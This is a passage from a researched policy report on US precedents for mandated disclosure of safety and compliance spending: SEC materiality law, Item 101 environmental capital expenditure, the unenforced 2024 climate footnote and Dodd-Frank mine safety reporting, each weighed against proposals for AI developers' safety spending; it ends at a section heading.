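# Precedents for mandated disclosure of safety and compliance spending in other industries

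## What firms can be made to report about safety, and why AI raises the question

A spending disclosure mandate is a legal duty to report how much money or other resources a firm devotes to a given purpose. Governments in the United States and Europe have imposed such duties, or similar ones, on polluters, mine operators, nuclear plants and energy utilities, and have asked firms in general about research, cybersecurity and climate. The report may go to investors, a regulator or a statistical office, and the public cannot always see it. Most of the American examples belong to securities law, which governs what firms must tell people who buy their shares.

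### How US company disclosure works

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress created in 1934 after the 1929 crash, sets what public companies must tell investors. A public company is, roughly, one whose shares trade on an exchange or have a large number of holders. It files an annual report on Form 10-K and a quarterly report on Form 10-Q. It must also report certain events, such as a major acquisition or a change of auditor, on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement, normally on Form S-1, as the AI developer Anthropic has done. Anyone can read these filings on the SEC's website. Private firms, however large, file almost none of them.

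Two sets of SEC rules govern the contents of a public company's annual report. Regulation S-K covers the narrative, including descriptions of the business, its risks, lawsuits against it, and management's explanation of the year's results. Regulation S-X covers the financial statements and their notes. An independent auditor tests the annual financial statements against the company's records and gives a formal opinion on them, so the company needs records to support each number. Nobody outside the firm has to test the narrative in that way. The auditor checks it for conflicts with the accounts, and executives face liability if it misleads investors, but a statement about "investing heavily in safety" doesn't have to be backed by accounting records. A spending figure in a note to the accounts therefore costs more to produce than the same figure in the narrative, and deserves more trust.

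### Materiality

Many of the SEC's narrative disclosure rules require companies to report only "material" facts, and liability for a misleading filing generally depends on materiality too. The test for materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC from the founder and his family and placed five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The board then agreed to sell TSC's assets to National in exchange for National's shares and warrants, and the two companies sent shareholders a joint proxy statement, the document that asks them for their votes. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, complaining among other things that the statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, or that TSC had told the SEC in its Form 10-K that National might count as its parent company.

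The appeals court agreed with Northway that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court reversed, with no dissent. Writing for the Court, Justice Thurgood Marshall instead required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important when deciding how to vote. He also described a material fact as one that a reasonable investor would probably have thought significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. This standard doesn't require proof that the fact would have changed a vote, only that it would have carried real weight in the decision. Marshall objected to "might" because managers who fear liability for every small omission would protect themselves by burying shareholders in trivia, which would lead shareholders to make worse decisions.

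Under the "total mix" standard, materiality depends on what else the reader already knows. The proxy statement had prominently disclosed National's 34% stake and its five nominees on the board, so the Court could not say that the chairmanship was an obviously important addition. The Court added that omitting the stake and the nominees would have made the statement misleading as a matter of law. A judge or jury decides less obvious cases at trial. *TSC* concerned a shareholder vote, but courts have since applied the same test to decisions to buy and sell shares. *Materiality in Review* (2024), a guide by the law firm Bracewell, still calls *TSC* the seminal case.

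This test considers only what matters to a reasonable investor. A $5 million cut in maintenance at a company with $20 billion in sales may be immaterial by that standard even if it matters a great deal to the people who live next to the plant. It may also be material, if it makes an expensive accident likely. A government that wants a safety figure from every firm in an industry, whatever its size, has to ask for that figure explicitly. The Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC write proxy rules "in the public interest or for the protection of investors", and lawyers disagree about how far such language extends beyond investors' own interests.

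### What counts as spending on safety

Accountants divide spending into capital and operating expenditure. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as plant or equipment. The firm records the purchase as an asset and deducts its cost from profit over several years. Operating expenditure covers running costs such as wages, energy and maintenance, which the firm deducts from profit in the year they arise.

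A hypothetical chemical factory buys a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from chimney gas, for $10 million. The scrubber should last ten years and costs another $2 million a year to run, in chemicals, electricity and technicians' wages. In the first year the factory pays $12 million, but the scrubber reduces its profit by only $3 million, which is one-tenth of the purchase price plus the running costs. In the second year the factory pays $2 million, and the scrubber again reduces profit by $3 million. A rule that required firms to report only capital expenditure would capture $10 million in the first year and nothing in the next nine, although the scrubber ran the whole time.

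Suppose that in the same first year the factory replaces its old furnace with a $30 million one that makes more product per hour and leaks less gas. This is a joint cost, meaning spending that serves both safety and production, so dividing it between them requires a convention. If the factory counts the whole furnace, its capital expenditure on safety for the year is $40 million. If it leaves the furnace out because it would have bought a new one anyway, the figure is $10 million. It could also compare the furnace with the cheapest one that has the same output and no better seals. If that one is priced at $24 million, the factory would count only the $6 million difference, for a total of $16 million. All three figures are defensible, but the largest is four times the smallest for the same factory and the same purchases, and the $16 million figure depends on the price of a furnace the factory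 didn't buy.

Spending is an *input measure*, meaning that it counts resources. A *conduct measure* counts things done or violations committed. At this factory, it might show that staff carried out the monthly valve test in eleven months out of twelve, or that an inspector cited the plant four times. An *outcome measure* counts the harm or performance that resulted, say 60 tonnes of sulphur dioxide released and two workers injured. Spending, conduct and outcomes can easily change independently. If the purchasing manager finds a cheaper chemical for the scrubber, running costs drop to $1.5 million and the air is no dirtier. If a shift supervisor bypasses the scrubber to finish a rush order, emissions go up but spending barely changes. People living nearby care about outcomes, but outcomes are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, since a badly run plant can go twenty years without an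 explosion.

Whichever measure a government picks, a disclosure rule may or may not have a *real effect*, meaning that it changes what firms do and not only what they report. Because it has to publish a number, the factory might buy a better scrubber, or it might just reclassify the furnace to change the number.

### Why the question arises for AI

Some researchers want frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to spend a set share of their resources on safety. The best-known proposal is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), published in *Science* in May 2024. It cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety, and called on major technology companies and public funders to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" towards safety and ethical use. The paper separately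 listed measures regulators should mandate, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A published budget split was not on the list, though it is hard to see how outsiders would check the one-third without it. Newer proposals count computing time instead of dollars. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log its workloads in hours of chip use and to disclose publicly how these divide between capabilities research and everything else. The pseudonymous forum writer ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asks for a quarter of computing power once models reach a set score on a capability index, and based the figure partly on the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes to safety. The furnace problem also applies here, since Dean and Larsen needed a separate supplement on where capabilities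 research stops.

Current laws require AI developers to produce documents and report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows 72 hours for most incidents. Neither state requires developers to report a spending figure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026,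 including the law Illinois has since enacted, does not list one among the common duties either. The closest provision is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises it as requiring companies that sign to resource their risk management teams appropriately, but this does not oblige them to publish how much they spend. Some proposals use spending figures to help determine which developers are covered. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, defines a "large" developer as one with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) had suggested a similar threshold for research or capital spending.

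### Nine regimes from other fields

The nine regimes below are the closest precedents, though not all of them require financial figures. The mine safety rule requires firms to report violations and deaths, and the cybersecurity rule requires them to report incidents and describe how they manage the risk.

| Regime | Who reports | What | To whom | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental capital spending, since the 1970s | US public companies | Material capital expenditure on pollution control facilities | SEC, in the narrative | Yes |
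| Climate footnote, adopted 2024, never enforced | US public companies | Costs and losses from severe weather; certain spending on carbon offsets and renewable energy certificates | SEC, in the audited accounts | Would have been |
| Mine safety, since 2010 | Public companies that operate US mines | Violations, orders, proposed penalties and deaths | SEC | Yes |
| Cybersecurity, since 2023 | US public companies | Material incidents; risk management and oversight | SEC | Yes |
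| Research and development | US public companies; firms in an official survey | Research and development costs, with more detail in the survey | SEC, in the audited accounts; Census Bureau | Accounts yes; survey answers only as totals |
| Pollution abatement survey, 1973 to 2005 with gaps | A sample of US manufacturing plants | Capital and operating expenditure on pollution control | Census Bureau | Only as totals |
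| Nuclear decommissioning funds | US reactor owners | Money set aside to dismantle each reactor, and the amount required | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Yes |
| California utility safety spending | Large investor-owned energy utilities | Authorised and actual spending on safety and maintenance programmes | California Public Utilities Commission | Yes |
| EU Taxonomy | Large companies in the EU | Share of turnover, capital expenditure and operating expenditure that meets EU environmental criteria | Investors and the public, in the annual report | Yes |

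## Environmental capital spending in US company filings since the 1970s

Since 1973, US securities law has required public companies to describe the material effects of environmental law on their capital expenditure, earnings and competitive position. Since 1976, they have also had to estimate their coming capital expenditure on "environmental control facilities", if the amount is material. The estimate includes the purchase of equipment such as scrubbers, but not the wages of the technicians who run it. In 1975, SEC staff had recommended a much broader requirement that included running costs and had no materiality test.

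### From petition to rule, 1971 to 1979

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to interpret their own laws in line with its environmental aims "to the fullest extent possible". The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that this applied to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In June 1971 it and an allied group petitioned the SEC to make companies describe, for each major product or activity, the pollution it caused and what it would take to reduce it. They wanted the information for people who vote or sell their shares because of how a company behaves, whom a judge later called "ethical investors".

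The SEC replied in July 1971 that companies already had to disclose material environmental costs. NRDC sued over the petition in March 1973. The next month the SEC turned its position into a rule, which NRDC also challenged. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Disclosure Rules* (1979), the federal district court in Washington sided with NRDC in December 1974 because the SEC had not told the public that the rule was meant to meet the agency's duties under the environmental act. Judge Charles Richey sent the matter back to the SEC and told it to find out how many investors cared about environmental information and how they could use it.

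The SEC then held nineteen days of hearings and received 353 written comments, according to *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1979), the D.C. Circuit opinion that eventually settled the case. Hundreds of companies objected in writing that the information would cost too much to gather and that shareholders weren't seriously interested in it.

The SEC's own staff were more sympathetic. In a memorandum of 9 September 1975, the SEC's *Disclosure recommendations regarding environmental equal employment and other socially significant matters*, they proposed that every company report:

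- capital expenditure on environmental control facilities in each of the last five years;
- operating costs of environmental protection in each of the last five years;
- estimated capital expenditure on such facilities in each of the next five years, if the company had reason to know it would have to spend the money;
- management's plan for financing that future spending.

The staff deliberately left out a materiality test. They thought the figures would let investors "discern a company's actual policy" on the environment, which can show in small sums as well as large ones. If a company bought equipment partly for production and partly for compliance, management was to divide the price "on a reasonable basis". The memorandum gave no method for dividing these joint costs, so a company that installed a new, cleaner furnace would have had to choose its own.

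The SEC's appointed commissioners rejected the plan within six weeks. Their October 1975 release listed disclosure of all environmental capital expenditures and expenses among five alternatives they had considered and rejected. The rule they adopted in May 1976 kept only a shortened version of the forward estimate of capital expenditure from the staff's list. Companies had to give the figure for the rest of the current year, the following year and any later period they considered material, and only if the amount was material.

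The Commission probably left out operating costs because it read the securities laws as covering financial information in a narrow sense, and held that the environmental act did not authorise disclosure rules unrelated to that purpose. Disclosing next year's equipment spending fits this view because it tells investors about cash the company has yet to spend. Last year's spending on scrubber chemicals and technicians' wages has already reduced reported profit, so an investor who cares only about profit learns less from seeing it listed separately. Companies must still describe any material effect of compliance on their earnings, including the effect of operating costs, but they don't have to put a number on those costs. The Census Bureau did ask factories for operating costs in its pollution abatement survey.

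The Commission also worried that such requests would have no clear limit. People at the hearings had named more than 100 social matters said to interest ethical investors. The Commission cited that number when it refused NRDC's parallel request for equal employment data, and said that disclosing all of these matters would make company filings unmanageable.

NRDC went back to court and won again in 1977. Judge Richey called the SEC's claims about cost "bald assertions" and faulted it for not considering a rule limited to the documents that shareholders receive before they vote. The D.C. Circuit reversed him in April 1979. It held that the environmental act made the environment one of the SEC's concerns without requiring any particular rule, and that Congress had left such policy judgments to the agency. The SEC had apparently believed that many commenters supported the spending proposal, but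 the court found little organised or documented support for it in the record, and neither NRDC nor Judge Richey had treated the proposal as significant. NRDC's original list did mention existing and projected expenditure, but its main demand was for information about the pollution itself, and by the time of the appeal nobody was pressing for disclosure of operating costs.

### US Steel

Five months later, on 27 September 1979, the SEC enforced its narrower rule against US Steel. Its order found that the company's reports for 1973 to 1977 had not met the environmental disclosure requirements. The Environmental Law Reporter notes that US Steel's officers and directors had known about its pollution problems since at least 1971, and that the company had estimated the cost of dealing with them several times. Its policy was to resist requirements it thought unreasonable and to put off buying pollution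 controls, even at the risk of heavy penalties. Its reports gave some compliance costs but left out material capital expenditure it expected to face later. *SEC Disclosure Requirements for Environmental Liabilities*, a 1995 comment in the *Tulane Environmental Law Journal*, puts the unreported estimates at $1.8 billion for 1979 to 1983.

The rule did not require US Steel to make estimates more than two years ahead, but the SEC maintained that the company had to disclose any material estimate it had. US Steel settled, agreeing to tell shareholders and prospective investors about the order and to study the cost of bringing all its plants into compliance, including penalties for failing to do so. The study went to the SEC and to the company's board, which also had to set up procedures for full and timely disclosure.

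On the same day, the SEC published guidance that applied the reasoning to all companies. A company that expects its costs to be materially higher after the two-year window may have to publish an estimate of them. Companies don't have to describe their environmental policy, but one that does must say enough to avoid misleading readers, so a steelmaker fighting regulators in court could no longer simply announce that it complied with environmental law.

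The case against US Steel was unusually easy to prove because the company's own files contained the numbers missing from its disclosures. A company that avoids making an estimate leaves much less evidence. *SEC Reporting of Environmental Liabilities* (Archer, McMahon and Crough, 1990) reported that the SEC had been involved in few other administrative proceedings over its environmental disclosure rules.

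### What Item 101 requires now

Item 101(c)(2)(i) of Regulation S-K, which the SEC rewrote in 2020, now contains the disclosure requirement. A company must discuss the material effects that complying with government regulations, "including environmental regulations", may have on its capital expenditure, earnings and competitive position. It must include estimated capital expenditure on environmental control facilities for the current year and any later period that is material. Before 2020, the item covered only environmental law and expressly required estimates for the following year. The SEC extended it to all government regulation partly because many companies already discussed other rules there.

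A company must disclose a figure only if several conditions are met. The spending must be capital expenditure on an environmental control facility, a term the item does not define. On an ordinary reading, the spending must also result from regulation, so equipment bought purely out of goodwill may not count. Finally, the information must be material to an understanding of the business as a whole. Management makes that judgment, though the SEC or a court can challenge it. The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2019), the proposal behind the 2020 changes, defended this approach on the ground that fixed requirements go out of date and may not suit every business, but acknowledged that they make companies easier to compare.

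The SEC did keep a fixed threshold for environmental lawsuits. Under Item 103, a company must report a case brought by a government body if the possible penalty reaches $300,000, a threshold raised from $100,000 in 2020. *The SEC Updates Its Environmental Disclosure Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, explains that a company may choose a higher threshold of up to $1 million or 1% of its current assets, whichever is less. A company may therefore have to report a possible $400,000 fine but not $40 million spent on pollution control equipment.

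A hypothetical chemical company has $20 billion in sales, $2 billion in pre-tax profit and $1.5 billion a year in capital expenditure. Next year it will spend $30 million on legally required scrubbers, or 2% of its capital budget and 0.15% of its sales. It also spends $90 million a year running its existing pollution controls. It is about to spend $200 million on new furnaces that pollute less than the old ones, but it is buying them mainly to raise output. If nothing else makes the scrubbers important to investors, the company can treat the $30 million as immaterial and leave it out. The disclosure item doesn't require a figure for the $90 million because it is an operating cost. Management could also argue that this cost, at 4.5% of profit, has no material effect on earnings, though that would be a closer call. The furnaces are arguably production equipment. The company could therefore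 lawfully report no environmental spending in a year when it spends $120 million on pollution control, not counting the furnaces. A company with $100 million in sales that bought the same scrubbers would almost certainly have to disclose them.

Some firms' environmental capital spending is too large to leave out of their filings. American Electric Power, a heavy coal user, estimated in its annual report that it would need $1.2 billion of capital over two years to meet sulphur dioxide rules and another $500 million to cut nitrogen oxides, according to *The Greening of GAAP* (2004), an article on the website of *CFO* magazine. A shareholder could use those figures to judge whether the company would have to borrow or seek higher electricity prices.

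Item 101 remains in force. In 2024 the SEC adopted a more ambitious successor, a climate disclosure rule, but never enforced it and proposed to withdraw it in June 2026 in *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*. Item 101 may change too, because SEC chair Paul Atkins has ordered a review of all of Regulation S-K, which he believes elicits a great deal of immaterial information. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he cites Justice Marshall's warning in *TSC* about burying shareholders in trivia. The review's first large proposal, in November 2026, deals with executive pay and leaves Item 101 unchanged.

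### Evidence on compliance and on what the figures mean

Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies obey the rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked into this in *Environmental Disclosure* (2004). It found 27 studies from 1995 to 2003 and discarded 12 because they had severe flaws or dealt with other questions. Nine of the remaining 15 tried to judge whether companies were meeting the SEC's environmental requirements, and most of those concluded that disclosure was inadequate. GAO would not endorse that conclusion, because the researchers had tested companies against items that the SEC didn't require or against their own reading of the rules. Without a company's internal records, outsiders can't tell whether it reports nothing because it has nothing to report, because it has decided that its costs are immaterial, or because it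 is breaking the rule.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had similar trouble with two studies of whether companies were reporting environmental lawsuits. When its officials checked one, they found that companies had disclosed some of what the agency's contractor had counted as missing. The EPA never published either study.

SEC staff can ask a company for more information, but in each of the five years before GAO reported, they reviewed only about 8 to 20% of annual filings. They also kept no record of how often their comments concerned the environment. The SEC's review of Fortune 500 filings in 2002 found relatively few environmental problems compared with other kinds, which is mild evidence against widespread evasion. However, GAO describes a study of 38 coal-burning utilities, all subject to the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. In their filings for that year, 22 estimated the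 cost of compliance and 16 did not. Some of the 16 may have needed to spend little or had no way yet to estimate the amount, but it would be surprising if that were true of all of them.

Later work suggests that many companies report figures they could have left out. Cho, Freedman and Patten (2012), in *Corporate disclosure of environmental capital expenditures*, studied large firms in industries that must report their toxic releases to a public EPA register. The overwhelming majority of the spending amounts these firms disclosed fell below numerical thresholds for materiality. Most firms that disclosed nothing were therefore probably complying with the rules, because their spending was immaterial too. Allowing for size and industry, firms that disclosed had worse pollution records than those that didn't, and their records did not improve more afterwards. The researchers conclude that companies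 use the figure to ease political and regulatory pressure. Part of the pattern could also arise because dirtier firms have more equipment to buy and so more to report, but that doesn't explain very well why they would publish amounts too small to matter to investors.

In *The accuracy of financial report projections of future environmental capital expenditures* (2005), Patten compared companies' projections with their later spending and found that they usually spent less than they had projected. Equipment may have turned out cheaper, or regulators may have allowed more time. But a large projection also makes a company look committed before it has spent anything, and Item 101 does not require the company to explain the difference a year later.

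Investors seem to make some use of environmental spending figures. Clarkson, Li and Richardson (2004), in *The Market Valuation of Environmental Capital Expenditures by Pulp and Paper Companies*, examined firms that spent $8.7 billion on pollution abatement equipment between 1989 and 2000. Investors treated this spending as a valuable investment when a low-polluting firm made it, but not when a high-polluting firm did. They also marked down the high polluters by an average of $560 million each, or 16.6% of their market value, which the researchers interpret as the cost of future cleanup. Gao, in *Do investors value environmental capital spending?*, found a similar split between electric utilities with low and high carbon emissions. The same spending can come from a firm that is ahead of the rules or from one that is struggling to catch up with them, and investors needed emissions data to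 tell the two apart. The spending rule doesn't supply those data, which for the paper companies came from other environmental reporting.

Item 101 would be hard to copy for AI because most safety work can't be physically identified the way a scrubber can. An inspector can find the scrubber, read its invoice and see that it does little except clean gas. Safety work on a model consists mostly of researchers' time and computing, and a developer may use the same chips to train a model and to test it for dangerous behaviour. Salaries and rented computing are mainly operating costs, which the SEC left out in 1976, while chips that a developer buys outright are joint costs. Under the rules in place since 2020, a public AI company would have to discuss any material effects of complying with AI safety laws, but Item 101 would not require it to give a figure for safety spending.

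## The climate spending footnote the SEC adopted in 2024 and never enforced

Item 101 leaves environmental spending in the unaudited narrative of a company's filings. In March 2024 the SEC voted three to two to adopt a climate rule, *The Enhancement and Standardization of Climate-Related Disclosures for Investors* (2024), that would have put certain costs into a note to the audited accounts. The rule, which never took effect, placed these accounting requirements in a new Article 14 of Regulation S-X and added narrative disclosures on climate risks, targets and greenhouse gas emissions to Regulation S-K.

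The SEC's 2022 proposal also covered what companies spend to prevent weather damage and to move to a lower-carbon economy. The adopted version of Article 14 mostly covered the cost of the damage itself.

### Which weather costs counted

The core of Article 14 was Rule 14-02, *Disclosures related to severe weather events and other information*. It required a company to add up what it had spent and lost during the year "as a result of severe weather events and other natural conditions". Its examples were hurricanes, tornadoes, flooding, drought, wildfires, extreme temperatures and sea level rise. The company had to give one total for costs and losses deducted from the year's profit, such as the bill for cleaning a flooded plant, and another for amounts on the balance sheet, such as the price of a new building to replace one that burned down. For each total, it also had to say which lines of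 the accounts contained the money.

A company did not have to decide whether climate change had caused a storm. According to Cooley PubCo (2024), a law firm's blog that quotes the SEC's reasoning at length, the note might have covered earthquakes too. The SEC did not define "severe" and expected each company to consider its location, its past experience and the size of the financial effect. A week at 40°C might therefore have counted as severe for a warehouse in Seattle but not for one in Phoenix.

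The note excluded two large categories, lost sales and spending on prevention. No transaction records the sales a company loses while its plant is under water, and a storm that has not happened cannot be the reason for a cost. The line between prevention and response was a little blurry. Deloitte's *Comprehensive Analysis of the SEC’s Landmark Climate Disclosure Rule* (2024) includes, in a worked example, $2 million that a manufacturer spends on moving equipment out of the way of an approaching hurricane. But a company that built a permanent $50 million flood wall and stayed dry would have reported nothing in the note, while a neighbour without a wall would have reported its flood damage. The weather figure was therefore closer to a measure of outcomes in dollars than to a measure of effort.

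### Attributing a cost to a storm

Many repairs have more than one cause. Under Rule 14-02, a company had to count the entire cost of a repair if the weather was "a significant contributing factor" in that cost, and none of it otherwise. Deloitte gives the example of an old window that breaks in a hurricane. Age may have weakened the window, but the company doesn't have to work out how much that added to the damage. If the hurricane contributed significantly, the company includes the whole repair.

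This convention spares accountants from estimating percentages they cannot check, but it overstates what the weather cost. If the company was going to replace the window next year anyway, the hurricane only brought the purchase forward by a year, but the note would still show the full price. The SEC did not define "significant". Deloitte pointed companies to existing accounting standards that use the word. Those standards generally set no fixed cut-off, though one presumes that an investor with 20% of a company's voting shares has significant influence over it.

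### The one per cent thresholds

Companies had to report the costs they deducted from profit if these totaled at least 1% of pre-tax profit or loss, but they could leave out any total under $100,000. For amounts on the balance sheet, the threshold was 1% of shareholders' equity (roughly what a company owns minus what it owes), and the minimum was $500,000. The minimums mattered mostly to small companies and those close to breaking even. Without the $100,000 minimum, a firm with a pre-tax loss of $3 million would have had to report a $30,000 roof repair. The SEC estimated that 1% of pre-tax profit or loss was below $100,000 at about 17% of companies in 2022, according to Cooley PubCo.

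If the hypothetical chemical company with $2 billion in pre-tax profit also has $10 billion in shareholders' equity, its thresholds are $20 million for costs deducted from profit and $100 million for costs recorded on the balance sheet. After a hurricane floods one of its plants, the company spends $25 million on cleaning and repairs, which it deducts from profit, and $60 million on new pumps and switchgear, which it records as assets. It has to report the $25 million in the note because that is over the first threshold, but it can leave out the $60 million because that is under the second. If an insurer pays $20 million towards the repairs, the company still has to report the full $25 million and list the insurance money separately.

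In *SEC's Final Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, a memorandum from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, Grannis, Lopez and colleagues (2024) criticised the profit test because it would give erratic results. If the same hurricane had struck in November, the chemical company might have recorded $12 million of the repairs in one year and $13 million in the next, and reported neither. If the company had settled a large lawsuit and made only $500 million before tax, its threshold would have fallen to $5 million, and $6 million of storm repairs would have appeared in the note. The SEC had already dealt with this problem in 2020, when it added revenue to a different test, for company acquisitions, because profit alone gave odd results for firms near break-even.

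Other critics thought 1% was too low. Many companies and auditors start from a rule of thumb that an item under 5% of the relevant total is probably immaterial, which would have let the chemical company leave out any storm that cost it less than $100 million. The SEC answered that a fixed percentage is clearer to apply, reduces underreporting and makes companies easier to compare. It is also a reasonable fix for one of the main weaknesses of Item 101, that outsiders can't tell what a company's silence means. Under Article 14, an investor who knew the chemical company's profit could have inferred from an empty note that its storm costs were below $20 million, if the company had classified them honestly.

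### Carbon offsets and the audit

Article 14 covered one kind of voluntary climate spending, the purchase of carbon offsets and renewable energy certificates. A carbon offset is a credit for greenhouse gas that someone else has avoided emitting or has removed from the air. A renewable energy certificate represents one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity delivered to the grid. A company had to report what it spent on these products if it had disclosed a climate target and relied on either one as a material part of its plan to reach that target. The 1% threshold did not apply to this spending.

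Deloitte gives the example of a company that starts the year with $70 million of offsets and certificates on its books. It buys another $25 million, uses $40 million against its emissions and writes off $5 million because some have lost value, which leaves $50 million at the end of the year. The note would show these movements and the company's accounting policy. An investor could then see how far the company was paying others to cut emissions instead of cutting its own. Spending on offsets is also unusually easy to count, because an outside seller invoices the company for them and they do nothing for production, so the company doesn't have to split their cost between production and climate purposes.

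Companies also had to say whether weather or their own published climate plans had materially changed the estimates behind their accounts. A utility that promised to close a coal plant ten years early, for instance, would have to spread the plant's remaining cost over fewer years. This part required a written explanation but no figure.

The rule required companies to put all of this in a note to the financial statements, which made it subject to the annual audit and management's internal controls. Some commenters wanted the figures in the narrative or in a separate report with a lighter check, because an audit would be expensive. The SEC kept them in the accounts, reasoning that an audit would make them more reliable. It also declined to add a safe harbour, the legal protection that covers many company forecasts outside the accounts. The largest companies would have had to start with their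 reports for 2025.

### The transition spending that the SEC dropped

The 2022 proposal was far more ambitious, and it drew more than 24,000 comment letters, over 4,500 of them unique by the SEC's count. It would have required companies to show how severe weather and "transition activities", broadly efforts to cut emissions or prepare for a lower-carbon economy, had affected each line of their accounts, including revenue. Companies would also have had to disclose their total spending on reducing climate risks, with separate figures for weather and transition, and for running costs and capital spending. This spending requirement resembled the disclosure SEC staff had recommended in 1975, but added a reporting threshold and an audit requirement.

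The proposal also set the threshold at 1%, but of different totals, which for spending were everything the company had expensed or capitalised in the year. The chemical company has about $18 billion in expenses and $1.5 billion in capital expenditure, so it would have had to report running costs above about $180 million and capital costs above $15 million. For this company, the final rule lowered the threshold for running costs to $20 million and raised the one for capital costs to $100 million, but it also counted much less of the company's spending towards them.

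Commenters objected that companies did not track spending in this way and had no systems to do it. They also pointed out that businesses constantly buy energy-saving equipment to cut costs. They asked how transition activities differed from these ordinary purchases, and how to allocate an expense that serves a core business purpose but also reduces climate risk.

Suppose the chemical company's $200 million of new furnaces burn less gas than the old ones, and its published climate plan lists them as a step towards its emissions target. As with any joint cost, the company could defend counting all, part or none of the price as climate spending. An auditor can confirm the price but has little basis for deciding how much of it should count.

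The SEC dropped the line-by-line requirement and left transition spending out of the financial statements "at this time". It instead adopted a requirement to disclose a "discrete set of actual expenses" that companies could attribute to severe weather. It noted that existing accounting standards might already require companies to disclose material transition spending. It also moved some of the transition disclosure to the narrative part of the rule, where companies would have had to describe material expenditures that resulted directly from their disclosed transition plans and targets. Management would have decided which expenditures counted, and companies would have had an extra year to prepare. Grannis and colleagues found it odd that companies did not get the same extra year for the audited note, which needed similar new systems.

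So the SEC never solved the allocation problem for transition spending, and moved the item to a place where a rough answer would do less harm. Its all-or-nothing test for storms would have worked badly here. Someone can inspect a broken window to judge whether a hurricane helped to break it, but whether climate policy was a significant factor in buying a furnace is largely a question about motive, and $200 million of reported spending would depend on the answer. A company that wanted to look green could cite its climate plan in every purchase memo.

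### Stay, abandonment and proposed rescission

Two energy companies sued on the day the SEC adopted the rule, and other challengers soon followed. A federal appeals court briefly blocked the rule on 15 March 2024, before a lottery sent all the cases to a different court, the Eighth Circuit. On 4 April the SEC suspended the rule until the litigation ended, but said it would still defend it.

After a change of administration, the commissioners voted on 27 March 2025 to stop defending the rule but did not repeal it. In July the SEC told the court it had no plans to reconsider the rule and asked the judges to decide the case anyway. On 12 September 2025 the Eighth Circuit instead put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through the normal public process or resumed its defence, and said the choice was the agency's responsibility. No court has ruled on whether the SEC could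 lawfully require the footnote.

On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the whole rule. It now argues that it never had the authority to adopt the rule and that the costs outweigh the benefits. It expects companies to give climate information voluntarily to investors who want it. Public pension managers disputed this in their comments, saying that the information is not always available without a mandate (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). A group of state financial officers supported the SEC, according to West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission*, which puts the estimated saving to companies at more than $7.9 billion. That estimate covers the emissions and narrative requirements as well as the footnote. Comments closed on 3 August 2026, and by early October the SEC had not finalized the rescission.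 California has its own climate disclosure laws, which business groups are fighting as compelled speech.

Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) points out that rescinding the rule should make no practical difference to what companies file with the SEC, because the rule never went into force. No company had to file the Article 14 note, so nobody knows whether it would have changed what firms spent, how they classified their costs or what investors paid for their shares. For the same reason, the estimates of the note's cost are forecasts.

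AI safety research is more like transition spending than storm damage. An accountant can start from the date of a hurricane and look for the bills that followed, but safety research has no such outside trigger. It goes on all year alongside product development, so it raises the same allocation problem as the furnaces. A note modelled on Article 14 could more easily capture the cost of responding to a safety incident, or fees paid to outside testers, which are invoiced as carbon offsets are. But the incident figure would tend to be highest for the developers with the worst accidents, and would be a poor measure of how much anyone had spent to prevent them.

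## Mine safety records in company filings under the Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act requires public companies that operate US mines to report violations, proposed penalties and deaths, but not what they spend on safety. Unlike the climate footnote, this rule took effect, in August 2010, and researchers have compared the companies it covers with those it doesn't.

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A month later Jay Rockefeller, one of the state's senators, proposed that mining companies disclose their safety records to investors. Congress added the idea to the Dodd-Frank Act as Section 1503, alongside disclosure rules on minerals from central African war zones and on payments to governments. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines, had published each mine's inspections, violations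 and injuries on its website since 2000, although Rockefeller complained that there was "no requirement to publicly disclose safety records". Section 1503 therefore mostly made companies repeat public data in their filings.

That makes the rule unusually useful to study, because any effect must come from where the data appear, not from the data themselves. The main evidence comes from *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016), a working paper later published in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* in 2017.

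### What mine operators report

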